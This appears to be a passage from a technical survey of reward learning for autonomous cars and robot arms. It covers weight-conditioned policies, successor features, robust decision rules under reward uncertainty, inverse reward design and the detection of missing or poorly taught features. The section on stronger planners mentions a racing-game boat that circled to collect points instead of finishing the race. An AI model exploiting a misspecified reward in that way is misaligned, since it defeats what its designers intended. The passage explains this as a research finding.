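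The usual planning method is model predictive control. Several times a second, the controller uses a model of the car and the traffic to search for the trajectory with the highest reward w·Φ(ξ) over the next few seconds. It follows the start of that trajectory, observes the new situation and searches again. A new w takes effect at the next search, without any training. However, the search has to finish in a fraction of a second, and it leaves out everything beyond its horizon. With a five-second horizon, avoiding a traffic jam a minute away adds nothing to the reward, however large the weight on travel time.

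Reinforcement learning does most of the computation before the drive. After training, choosing an action takes one pass through a neural network, and the policy can take distant consequences into account. But the weights w can no longer be adjusted directly, because they have shaped all the parameters of the network. Changing them requires retraining the network, which can take hours or days.

A weight-conditioned policy π(a | s, w) takes the reward weights w as an input, so it doesn't need retraining when they change. The algorithm varies w during training, and the network learns how behaviour should change with it. After training, a new w takes effect at the next action. However, training has to cover a range of preferences, and the policy may behave badly for weights that training covered poorly.

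### How the weights enter training

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy so that actions with better results become more likely. The direction of the adjustment is the average of

∇ log π(a | s) × A(s, a),

where the advantage A says how much more reward an action leads to than the policy's average in that state. With several features, the algorithm can estimate one advantage per feature and combine them at the end:

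A(s, a) = w·(A₁(s, a), …, Aₖ(s, a)).

In the merging example, the features (progress, negative discomfort) are (3, −2) for the brisk merge (A), (1, −0.5) for the gentle merge (B) and (0, 0) for waiting (W). A new policy that picks each option a third of the time averages (1.33, −0.83), so the brisk merge has an advantage of 1.67 on progress and −1.17 on comfort. The weighted sum of these advantages is 1.1 under w1 = (0.8, 0.2), so training makes the brisk merge more likely. Under w3 = (0.2, 0.8), the sum is −0.6, and training on the same recorded trips makes the brisk merge less likely.

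Under w3, the gentle merge starts with an advantage of 0.2, although waiting is the best option. The policy's average reward rises from −0.4 towards 0 as it stops choosing the brisk merge. Once the average passes −0.2, the advantage of the gentle merge turns negative, and training also steers the policy away from it.

### Why behaviour changes in jumps

If the two weights sum to one and p is the weight on progress, the car waits when p is below 1/3, merges gently when p is between 1/3 and 3/7 (about 0.43), and merges briskly above that. Raising p from 0.42 to 0.44 therefore switches the car from the gentle merge to the brisk one and quadruples the discomfort, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.95 does not change the car's behavior.

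The reward hardly changes at the switch, because the two merges are equally good there. At p = 0.44, a car that still merged gently would lose only 0.04 in reward. But the passenger feels the full difference between the two merges, and if the estimate of p moves back and forth across 0.43 from one correction to the next, the car will alternate between them.

Behaviour can change gradually with the weights w when the options form a continuum. For example, a car that balances staying near the lane centre against keeping its distance from parked cars shifts sideways a little with each small change in w. Behaviour can jump when the options are discrete, such as merging before or after a lorry, or when no choice of weights makes the intermediate compromises optimal.

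### Scoring known policies under new weights

A car that already has a policy for hurried drivers and another for relaxed ones should not have to start from nothing when a driver's weights lie in between. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to evaluate old policies under new weights without running them again. The successor features ψ(s, a) of a policy are the discounted feature totals that the car collects on average if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. They are feature expectations, calculated separately for each possible next action. The weights factor out as before:

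Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w.

Ordinary reinforcement learning methods can learn ψ by treating each feature as the reward. Re-scoring an action under new weights then only requires multiplying its ψ by those weights. A change in the car or the road requires more computation, because ψ has to be learned again.

To act, the car computes Q for every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues called this generalized policy improvement and proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy from any state.

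The resulting behavior can also be better than every policy in the library. For example, a library might have one policy that always merges briskly and one that always waits, and both are worth 0 to a new driver with weights (0.4, 0.6). But ψ also describes what happens if the car begins with some other action. A gentle merge scores 0.1, so the car merges gently, although neither stored policy ever does.

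The method evaluates each action as if the car will follow a stored policy afterwards, so it can miss a gentle merge that needs two unusual actions in a row, such as easing off on the slip road and then moving over slowly. Errors in Q also weaken the guarantee. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the new policy can fall short of the best stored one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at a discount factor of 0.98. The estimates are likely to be least accurate for actions that the stored policies rarely take, and the car needs those actions to improve on the stored policies.

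*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) offers another way to build a weight-conditioned policy, by treating the whole library as one policy with w as an input. The remaining problem is choosing which weights to train on. With only the brisk merge and waiting in the library, the best available reward is 5p − 2 when p is above 0.4 and 0 when it is below. The two lines meet at p = 0.4, called a corner weight. The largest possible improvement always lies at a corner or an end of the range, because the optimal reward is convex in the weights and the library's best reward is linear between corners. Training at p = 0.4 finds the gentle merge, which creates new corners at 1/3 and 3/7. Training at these two corners finds nothing better, so the library is complete.

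### One policy for a heavy truck

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* uses corner weights to train a single network for a simulated 44-tonne truck. The truck must cover 3 kilometres of three-lane motorway within 200 decisions. Its eight actions are to set a gap of one, two or three seconds to the vehicle ahead, raise or lower the target speed by 1 metre per second, keep the current settings, or change lane to the left or right. Conventional controllers carry out each action.

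The safety reward is €4.41 for arriving and −€1,000 for a collision. The time reward is −€50 per hour, the driver's wage, and the energy reward is −€0.50 per kilowatt-hour, the price of electricity. Because all three rewards are in euros, weighting them equally maximises profit, and doubling the price of electricity is equivalent to doubling the weight on energy.

The training algorithm extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the action probabilities. One iteration works as follows:

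1. Find the corner weights of the policies so far and select the one with the largest estimated room for improvement.
2. Drive in the simulator, with that w about half of the time and with weights from earlier iterations otherwise, so that the network doesn't forget them.
3. For each action, let the network produce one score per objective. Combine the scores with w and turn the result into probabilities.
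4. Estimate an advantage for each objective, combine these with w, and update the network.

Step 1 needs an estimate of the best achievable reward. PPO doesn't learn Q values for actions, so the researchers used action probabilities instead. Where the stored policies disagree, the estimate follows the policy that gives its chosen action the highest probability. The theorem on generalized policy improvement does not cover this heuristic, since a policy can give a high probability to the wrong action.

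Safety depends on a separate filter as well as on the weights. The filter removes any lane change for which the gaps are too small, whatever w is. Fewer policies were collision-free without it.

After a million training steps, each of 500 weight vectors was tested on five trips. The 19 policies kept for the empty road had no collisions, and no other policy beat them on both costs. The table shows four of them.

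| Average speed | Trips completed | Energy cost | Driver cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m/s | 0% | €0.20 | €2.78 |
| 19.0 m/s | 100% | €1.63 | €2.20 |
| 21.2 m/s | 100% | €1.76 | €1.98 |
| 23.0 m/s | 100% | €2.35 | €1.80 |

Between 19 and 23 metres per second, changing w smoothly trades time against energy. The cheapest policy costs €3.74 per trip, close to the calculated minimum of €3.68 for a truck at constant speed. But no value of w produces an average speed between 2 and 19 metres per second. Every truck that averages less than 15 runs out of time and costs about €2.78 in wages, so only the ones that use the least energy can be optimal among them. A user who gradually raises the weight on energy will therefore at some point get a truck that barely moves.

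In medium traffic, 11 of the 22 policies on the front failed to complete some or all of their trips. The discount factor may contribute to this. At 0.98 per step, the reward for arriving 150 steps later is worth only about 5% of its full value at the start of the trip.

The researchers also compared their network with an earlier corner-weight method based on Q values, using 50 test weight vectors in medium traffic. With the behaviour each method produces for the requested w, the average weighted return was −0.30 for the network and −22.7 for the earlier method. If a user could instead pick the best of each method's learned behaviours for each w, the averages would be 0.34 and −0.16. The network is better on both measures, but it does not always produce the best behaviour it has learned for the requested w.

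Five trips without a collision are also weak evidence that a policy is safe. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten would complete all five without crashing 59% of the time.

### Learning the feature rewards as well

The truck's engineers supplied a formula for each of the three rewards. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* instead learns reward functions from comparisons between trajectories, each made under a stated weight vector. A neural network outputs one reward per objective, and the Boltzmann model predicts each preference from the weighted sum of these rewards. Comparisons under a single w would determine only this sum, not the individual rewards, so the method uses comparisons of the same pair of trajectories under several weight vectors. Whenever the reward network changes, the algorithm recalculates the rewards in its stored experience.

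Envelope Q-learning trains the policy. To estimate the next state's value under w, the algorithm uses w to score the best actions it has learned for all weight vectors, including w itself. As in generalized policy improvement, this lets experience with one preference improve the policy for another.

On a simulated three-lane motorway with rewards for speed, driving in the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions, the method did better on average over five runs than the same algorithm with the true rewards. The paper suggests that comparisons keep the policy from putting too much emphasis on speed early in training. This is possible, but a program calculated the comparison labels from the true rewards, so they contained no extra information. The learned rewards must have been easier to optimise, and that may not be true in other tasks. In a game about gathering resources, the learned rewards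 led to a poorer range of trade-offs than the true ones.

Each round of questions required 3,000 answers, one for each of 300 pairs under each of ten weight vectors. A person would also have to judge each pair as if they cared, say, 70% about speed and 10% about collisions, which seems much harder than saying which trip they prefer.

The paper's proofs assume that the best policy for any weight vector remains the best for all weights within some fixed distance. This assumption fails at every switching point, such as p = 3/7 in the merging example. If it were true, one policy would be best for all weights. The practical harm is small, because a policy used slightly past its switching point loses little reward.

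### Planning with the average weights

So far, the car has acted on a single w. If it has a belief instead, the simplest rule is to maximise the expected reward. The features of a trajectory are the same whatever the person wants, so

E[w·Φ(ξ)] = E[w]·Φ(ξ),

and the car only has to average the weights once and plan with the result. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) chooses this rule for its simplicity and acknowledges that it disregards the uncertainty.

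After the driver in the merging example picked B over A once, the probabilities of w1, w2 = (0.5, 0.5) and w3 were 0.16, 0.33 and 0.51. The mean weights are about (0.39, 0.61), which give A a reward of −0.03, B a reward of 0.09 and W a reward of 0. Averaging alone therefore leads the car to compromise by choosing B, the gentle merge, which is not the best option under any of the three candidates.

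However, a car given (0.39, 0.61) as the exact weights would do the same. The spread of the belief would matter if the car could ask the driver before acting, or if its designer wanted to limit how badly it could perform for any one kind of driver.

### The worst case needs a common zero

A more cautious rule finds each option's lowest reward across the candidate weights and picks the option for which it is highest. The lowest reward is −1.0 for the brisk merge (under w3) and −0.2 for the gentle merge, while waiting always scores 0, so the car waits.

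This sensible-looking result depends on an arbitrary constant in the rewards. Adding 5 to every reward under w3 doesn't change what a driver with those weights prefers, but the lowest rewards become 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B and 0 for W, so the "cautious" car now merges briskly. The mean rule is unaffected because the addition raises every option's average by the same amount.

This can also happen unintentionally, because moving a feature's zero point has the same kind of effect as adding 5, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design*. If an engineer measures progress relative to the brisk merge (A), so that A counts as 0 and waiting as −3, the worst-case rule switches from waiting to A. Waiting won the original comparison only because its features happened to be zero, which meant that another option could beat it only by having a positive reward under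 all three weight vectors.

Rewards therefore need a common reference point to be comparable across candidate weights. One option is to subtract the reward of a baseline, such as the demonstrator's behaviour, under the same weights, which cancels any constant. Another is to use regret, the shortfall from the best option under each candidate. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures policies by their regret. Its robot asks for a demonstration in the state where its policy could have the most regret and stops asking once that regret is small enough.

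Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried subtracting log Z(w), the logarithm of the Boltzmann normalising sum, which gives the log-probability that a person with those weights would choose the option. The table applies all these rules to the same three candidates. Higher values are better except in the last row.

| Rule | A, brisk | B, gentle | W, wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0 | B |
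| Worst reward | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0 | W |
| Worst reward, with 5 added under w3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | A |
| Worst reward relative to B | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 | B |
| Worst log-probability | −1.78 | −1.64 | −2.34 | B |
| Largest loss against the best option | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | A |

With a baseline, the worst-case rule picks another option only if it beats the baseline under every candidate. No option in this example does, so the rule picks whichever option the engineer chose as the baseline. The engineer therefore decides openly what the car should do when in doubt, rather than leaving it to a hidden assumption about zero.

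None of these remedies fixes the scale of the rewards, and the mean rule also depends on that scale. If all rewards under w3 doubled and the belief stayed the same, the mean reward of the gentle merge would fall to −0.01 and the car would wait. The car's choice therefore depends on the convention that sets the scale of the weights.

### Between the mean and the worst case

A belief often consists of thousands of sampled weight vectors, and a single outlier can then determine the worst case. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is less extreme because it averages the results over the worst share of the belief, such as the worst 10%. A sample with a probability of 0.1% makes up only a hundredth of that 10%. The related value at risk is the result at the edge of the worst share. It does not reflect how bad the results get beyond that point and is much harder to optimise.

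Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine CVaR with the mean. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

where the designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. In the merging example, the worst 10% of the belief consists entirely of w3 for both merges, so CVaR equals the worst reward. The car merges gently if λ is above about 0.69 and waits otherwise. For a task with a limited number of states and known dynamics, BROIL is a linear program, and a laptop can solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

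BROIL can optimize either the reward itself or the reward relative to the demonstrator's. Brown and colleagues compared the two in a small grid of white and red cells. A single demonstration stayed on white cells, which showed that red was worse but not how much worse. At λ = 0, the policy optimized relative to the demonstrator avoided red completely. The policy optimized for the reward itself took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also have negative reward and a long detour would cross many of them. Both policies are defensible forms of caution.

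Both versions of BROIL had better worst-case results than maximum-entropy IRL and an older worst-case method. The researchers measured these results over the same belief that BROIL had used in its optimisation, so the comparison favours BROIL and doesn't show how it would perform if the belief were wrong.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to continuous motion with unknown dynamics. The algorithm runs the current policy and scores the same trajectories under every sampled reward, which takes more computation but no additional driving. It then follows the ordinary policy gradient, with extra emphasis on the reward samples under which the policy currently does worst. If the rewards are linear, this amounts to training with an average of the sampled w that favours those samples and changes as the policy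 improves.

Uncertainty about the reward can also be a reason to try a manoeuvre. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a drone in simulation with a bonus for manoeuvres that several learned reward models scored differently. This makes sense while crashes do no damage and people or programs are still supplying comparisons, because comparing unfamiliar manoeuvres is the most informative. On a real road, the same bonus would reward a car for manoeuvres whose value to its passengers is unknown.

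### Hand-written weights as evidence

Caution is useful only if the robot's belief about the weights is uncertain where it should be. An engineer who writes weights by hand gives the robot a single vector, with no uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat that vector as evidence about what the engineer wants. In their example, a designer named Alice tests her robot on dirt and grass and forgets that it might encounter lava.

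They assume that designers tend to choose weights that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Let v be the weights that Alice wrote and μ(v) the feature expectations of the resulting behaviour in her test environment. The probability that she writes v when her true weights are w is then

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β w·μ(v)),

and Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about w. The normalising sum runs over all the weights Alice could have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem. A convenient approximation is to run the robot with v in the test environment, treat the result as β demonstrations by Alice, and apply maximum-entropy IRL.

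The test environment contains no lava, so the lava feature is zero in every trajectory there. Every possible value of the lava weight explains Alice's choice equally well, so the belief about that weight stays as wide as the prior. The beliefs about the dirt and grass weights become narrower.

When a robot is uncertain about the reward weights, its plan depends on its decision rule. Suppose that each step reduces the total reward by 1, a shortcut across one cell of lava saves four steps, and the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. A robot that plans with the mean weight, which is 0, treats lava as harmless and takes the shortcut. A robot that guards against the worst case goes around, because the shortcut would earn 6 less than the detour if the weight were −10.

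In simulated grid worlds where lava made up 5% of the cells, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written weights literally. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings for lava, one indicating grass and the other the target. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements per cell and no lava feature. The method still helped, but it did worse when the designer had trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to learn about the raw measurements from behaviour planned on the labels, which are not a linear function of those measurements.

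The planner worked much better when it chose the worst weights separately for each step than when it chose them once for the whole trajectory, even though choosing per step is more pessimistic. The researchers suspect that this compensated for a rough approximation of the belief, because a single sample rarely contains the worst case for every type of terrain at once. The best baseline was the average feature counts from the training environment. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation, since their test maps were similar to the training map.

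Alice was also simulated, and no experiment tested whether real engineers choose weights as the formula assumes. The method also avoids everything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the method this way.

### When a better planner makes things worse

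Even small errors in the weights can have serious effects when a planner searches extensively. Suppose a driver's true weights are (0.4, 0.6), but the car has learned (0.5, 0.5). The table adds two more aggressive manoeuvres that only a powerful planner would find.

| Manoeuvre | Features | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle merge | (1, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Brisk merge | (3, −2) | 0.5 | 0 |
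| Cutting in at speed | (10, −8) | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Forcing others to brake | (20, −17) | 1.5 | −2.2 |

Each improvement in the planner raises the learned reward and lowers the true one. The gap between the two rewards is the error in the weights multiplied by the features, so it grows as the features become more extreme. A search for the highest learned reward also tends to find options whose reward is overestimated because of this error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a boat in a racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race.

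Careful engineering doesn't remove such errors. Merk and colleagues found that hand-written rewards for the drone acrobatics agreed with human judgement on only 60.7% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Closely optimising such a reward will often produce flights that people like less.

As in feature matching, the error in comparing two trajectories is at most the error in the weights times the distance between their features. Staying close to demonstrated behaviour therefore limits this error, but misses any better behaviour further away. This may be another reason why the training environment was the best baseline in the lava experiments.

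A belief over the weights protects the robot from a bad plan only if it gives some probability to weights close to the true ones. If the robot's features in the lava world were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of them would describe what Alice wants. Every candidate set of weights would then be wrong, and guarding against the worst of them might not keep the robot out of the lava.

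## Missing, irrelevant and poorly taught features

A belief about the weights covers only the features on the robot's list. Learning the weights can go wrong in three ways. A feature that matters to the person may be missing from the list. A feature that is irrelevant to the task may be given a weight by coincidence. Or the person may have paid little attention to a relevant, listed feature while teaching, so the data don't accurately reflect how much it matters.

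Suppose someone guides a robot arm that carries coffee across a table. If they want the cup kept away from their body and the robot does not measure that distance, a feature is missing. If the robot measures its distance from an apple, and the apple happens to lie next to a laptop that the person avoids, the robot may learn to avoid apples. And if the person concentrates so hard on keeping the cup upright that it passes the laptop at varying distances, the robot may infer that the laptop doesn't matter.

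### How another weight absorbs a missing feature

Suppose the laptop stands directly in front of the person, so every path is as far from the laptop as from the person. The direct path stays 1 unit from both, while a detour stays 4 units from both but is 2 units longer. The person's true weights are 1 on distance from their body and −1 on extra length, so the direct path's reward is 1 and the detour's is 4 − 2 = 2.

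The robot has a feature for distance from the laptop but none for distance from the body. With a weight of 1 on the laptop feature, it calculates the correct reward for both paths and predicts the person's choices as well as the true weights would. More demonstrations at this table only make the robot more confident in that weight.

Then somebody moves the laptop. One path now passes 1 unit from the person and 4 from the laptop, and another path of the same length passes 4 units from the person and 1 from the laptop. The robot calculates a reward of 4 for the first path and 1 for the second, but the true rewards are 1 and 4. It therefore carries the coffee close to the person to keep it away from the laptop.

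This can happen even when the two distances are unequal. If each unit of distance from the laptop had come with two units of distance from the body, the robot would have learned a laptop weight of 2.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, observed this with real demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot's only features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. From one starting position, some people's paths also stayed well clear of the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they were avoiding the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took the shortest way around their bodies, and no set of weights explained their paths well.

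### When no weights explain the input

A poor fit under every set of weights is a warning that something may be missing. To detect it, Bobu and colleagues stop treating the rationality coefficient β as a constant. The robot keeps a joint belief over w and β and updates both after each input:

P(w, β | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | w, β) P(w, β).

With the length of w fixed at 1, a high β for some w means those weights explain the input well. If β is low for every w, the input looks random under any assumption about what the person wants. At β = 0, the input is equally probable under all weights, so it does not change the belief about w.

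In the merging example, suppose the driver pulls onto the hard shoulder to let an ambulance pass. This loses one unit of progress and one of comfort, and the car has no feature for ambulances. Pulling over has a reward of −1 under w1 = (0.8, 0.2), w2 = (0.5, 0.5) and w3 = (0.2, 0.8), and no other option has a lower reward. The table shows how likely the driver is to pull over when the brisk merge, the gentle merge and waiting are also available. The last two rows show the car's belief afterwards, starting from equal priors.

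| | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of pulling over at β = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability of pulling over at β = 1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Probability of pulling over at β = 5 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Belief if β is fixed at 1 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Belief if β could be 0, 1 or 5 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

With β fixed, the car infers that the driver probably cares most about comfort. When the car also infers β, it assigns a probability of 0.74 to β = 0 and learns much less about the weights.

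Bobu and colleagues tested this on the arm with 19 weight vectors and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. When people demonstrated how to avoid the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to a high β for the correct weights. When people kept the cup away from their bodies, in a layout where doing so didn't also keep it away from the laptop, β was low for every weight vector.

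However, a low β does not prove that a feature is missing. The robot's table feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal path dropped to the table immediately. People lowered the cup gradually, and the robot could not clearly identify the right weights from a single demonstration, though it could from all 12 together. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of human choice. A longer feature list also makes a missing feature harder to detect, because some combination of weights will fit almost any single demonstration.

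### Learning less from a puzzling push

The joint belief takes too long to compute while an arm is moving. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, which introduced the idea for physical corrections, uses a shortcut that depends on how efficient a push is. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from their body and happens to lower it slightly. A robot that only has a feature for height will learn to stay closer to the table. But someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed it straight down. The estimate is

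β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions of the push.

For example, if a person pushes with a force of 3 downwards and 4 sideways, a downward push of 3 alone would have lowered the arm just as much. With k = 2, β̂ is 2 / (2 × (25 − 9)) ≈ 0.06. If the sideways force were only 0.5, β̂ would be 4.

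The robot converts β̂ into a probability p that a known feature explains the push. The usual correction rule then becomes, roughly,

w = ŵ + αp[Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)],

so a push that makes no sense to the robot hardly changes the weights. To calibrate p, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 people whose purpose they knew. On average, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had a feature for what the person was correcting (p = 0.0017).

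Twelve people then corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the version that estimated β stayed significantly closer to the desired behaviour than the version with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants noticed less unintended learning when β was estimated (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate either version as significantly better at the task or at understanding them. These ratings are unsurprising, because estimating β only limits unintended learning, and the robot still cannot learn what the person wanted. It may also discard a clumsy push that it could have learned from.

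### Teaching the robot a new feature

To learn what the person wanted, the robot needs a new feature. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the robot asks for one when β̂ is low. The person teaches it with feature traces, which are short motions along which the feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems safe.

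Nobody has to put a number on the feature. A trace of 31 states contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs in which the earlier state should have the higher value. A neural network learns a feature φ from these pairs using the Boltzmann formula, with feature values in place of rewards:

P(φ(s) > φ(s′)) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)).

Training also moves the values at the start of all traces towards the same high value and those at the end towards the same low value. The robot then adds the feature with a weight of 0 and returns to the push it could not explain, which can now change that weight.

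An expert needed only four traces to teach a physical arm its height above the table or its distance from a laptop. A more complicated feature that discouraged passing over or between two objects had only roughly the right shape after ten traces. Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features had much smaller errors than an untrained network, and the difference from an expert's features was not statistically significant.

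Traces also made the reward easier to learn. When an expert used them to teach one missing feature, the learned rewards generalised better than those of a neural network trained on demonstrations. The demonstrations contained about twice as many states as the traces, so a lack of data does not explain the network's poorer generalisation. The advantage was less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

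This method relies on the person knowing which feature is missing and being able to demonstrate it. Distance from an object is easy to demonstrate, but slowing down near objects is harder. The researchers also had to choose the network's inputs. When it received both positions and orientations, it learned spurious correlations, so they trained it on one or the other. Someone therefore still had to know whether the new feature involved position or orientation.

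### Features learned from comparisons

A person can compare two trajectories without identifying the missing feature. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, asked 15 licensed drivers 100 questions each about pairs of simulated drives. Four hand-written features covered lane keeping, speed, heading and collision avoidance. A small neural network computed a fifth, and training adjusted both the network and the reward weights to predict the driver's answers.

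On 75 further questions, adding the learned feature improved prediction accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best. The learned feature also made the planned driving more personal. With the hand-written features alone, the best trajectories were almost identical for all but one driver.

It is less clear that this feature supplied something missing. The network's inputs were the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car. The hand-written features already used essentially the same information, so much of the improvement may have come from combining it more flexibly. The inputs also limited what the network could learn, because distance alone does not show whether the other car is ahead or behind. After Katz and colleagues added an input that helped to distinguish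 the two, one driver's feature showed a preference for being in front.

A learned feature makes the weights harder to interpret because it can overlap with the hand-written features. One driver's learned feature combined heading, collision avoidance and staying on the road. For some drivers, the learned feature favoured turning right, and the hand-written heading feature cancelled this out. Suppose the heading feature and the learned feature both have a weight of 0.5, but the learned feature falls by 0.6 for every unit increase in the heading feature. The effective weight on heading is then 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, so an engineer can't read the 0.5 as the rate at which heading trades off against other features.

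Mehta and Losey use a neural network instead of a weighted sum. The network can take known features as extra inputs, but an engineer can't read or edit a separate weight for each one.

### Language models as a filter

A language model could also suggest features from a description of the task. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) mention this option in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, but in their experiments they use hand-written features and use the language model for the simpler job of removing irrelevant ones.

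In one simulation, a robot arm carries coffee past a laptop and a person. Four features matter: distance from the laptop, height above the table, distance from the person and how upright the cup is. Four others measure the distance from an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen. GPT-5.2 receives the task description and all eight features, then judges whether a typical person would consider each one necessary. Removing four features also saves computation, because the next step considers every possible subset and the number of subsets falls from 256 to 16.

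The filter reflects what most people want, which may not be what a particular user wants. It is instructed to reject any feature whose effect is unclear, so a user with an unusual concern about the apple could lose the feature they need. The simulations do not test this, because the simulated users never cared about any of the four distractors.

### Indifference or inattention

Filtering leaves the third fault, in which a relevant feature received too little attention. Merker and colleagues model attention by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

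P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢwᵢΦᵢ(ξ)).

The laptop's coefficient βᵢ is close to zero if the person ignores the laptop while demonstrating, and its weight wᵢ is close to zero if the person does not care about it. The product βᵢwᵢ is the same either way, so demonstrations of this kind cannot distinguish the two cases, however many there are.

Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Suppose the cup passes the laptop at 10, 40, 25, 55 and 20 centimetres. The variance is 312.5, but whether that is high depends on the feature and the task, so the robot compares it with simulations in which the demonstrator either optimises the feature or ignores it. If a variance like this is four times as likely when the simulated demonstrator ignores the laptop, then with equal priors there is an 80% chance that the person ignored it too.

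This test can miss a feature that was poorly taught because it stayed constant, for example if an obstacle was always out of the way. The feature's variance would then be low, and the robot could mistake it for one that the person had controlled carefully.

After finding a poorly taught feature, the robot tells the person which one it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It then fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations, with different attention coefficients for each batch. In the original batch, the laptop feature has a low coefficient and the other features have high ones. In the new batch, this is reversed.

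In simulations with one poorly taught feature, these requests led to better rewards than requests about randomly chosen features. Table height had the least room for improvement, because paths that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low.

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a physical arm. Before the new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed its current behaviour, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers measured the true reward of the trajectories that the learned weights ranked highest, as a share of the range of true rewards across all test trajectories. This share rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its behaviour.

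Most of this benefit came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same attention coefficients in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without those coefficients, the reward fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. In practice, though, the robot can assume where the person's attention was only if the robot directed it there.

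Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the participants' workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it. The request was also ambiguous. When the robot was uncertain about "distance to the laptop", some participants moved the cup as far away as possible, and others showed a safe working distance that was closer than before. The study did not test the robot's diagnosis, because the researchers always gave the robot the correct feature.

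### Editing the belief before asking questions

Asking for new demonstrations burdens someone who has already struggled to demonstrate the task. In a follow-up study by Merker and colleagues, the robot asks comparison questions instead. As before, it uses variance and a language model to divide the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant ones. It then adjusts its belief about each group before asking any questions.

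The robot first fits a Gaussian distribution to samples of the weights inferred from the demonstrations. The edits change its mean and its precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix:

1. For well-taught features, keep the mean and the covariance, including correlations within the group.
2. For poorly taught features, set the precision to zero. This makes the belief flat, so the weights can take any value that the limit ‖w‖ ≤ 1 allows.
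3. For irrelevant features, set the mean to zero and keep the belief narrow. The precision is the median precision of the well-taught features, multiplied by the share of language-model votes that called the feature irrelevant.
4. Remove all correlations between the three groups.

The table shows an illustrative case with one feature of each kind. The language model labelled the apple irrelevant in nine of ten votes.

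| Feature | Diagnosis | Weight after demonstrations (mean ± standard deviation) | Weight after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | Well taught | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
| Distance from person | Poorly taught | −0.1 ± 0.2 | Flat |
| Distance from apple | Irrelevant | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0 ± 0.21 |

Before the edits, the robot would have put off asking about distance from the person. Now it is most uncertain about that feature's weight, so choosing questions by information gain automatically leads it to ask about distance.

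Merker and colleagues tested the edits in two simulated scenes, each with four relevant features and four distractors. One or two of the relevant features were poorly taught, which gave 20 cases. Compared with standard active learning, the edited belief improved the true reward of the top-ranked trajectories by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where a robot carried a sharp utensil and both the distance from a person and the direction of the utensil were poorly taught.

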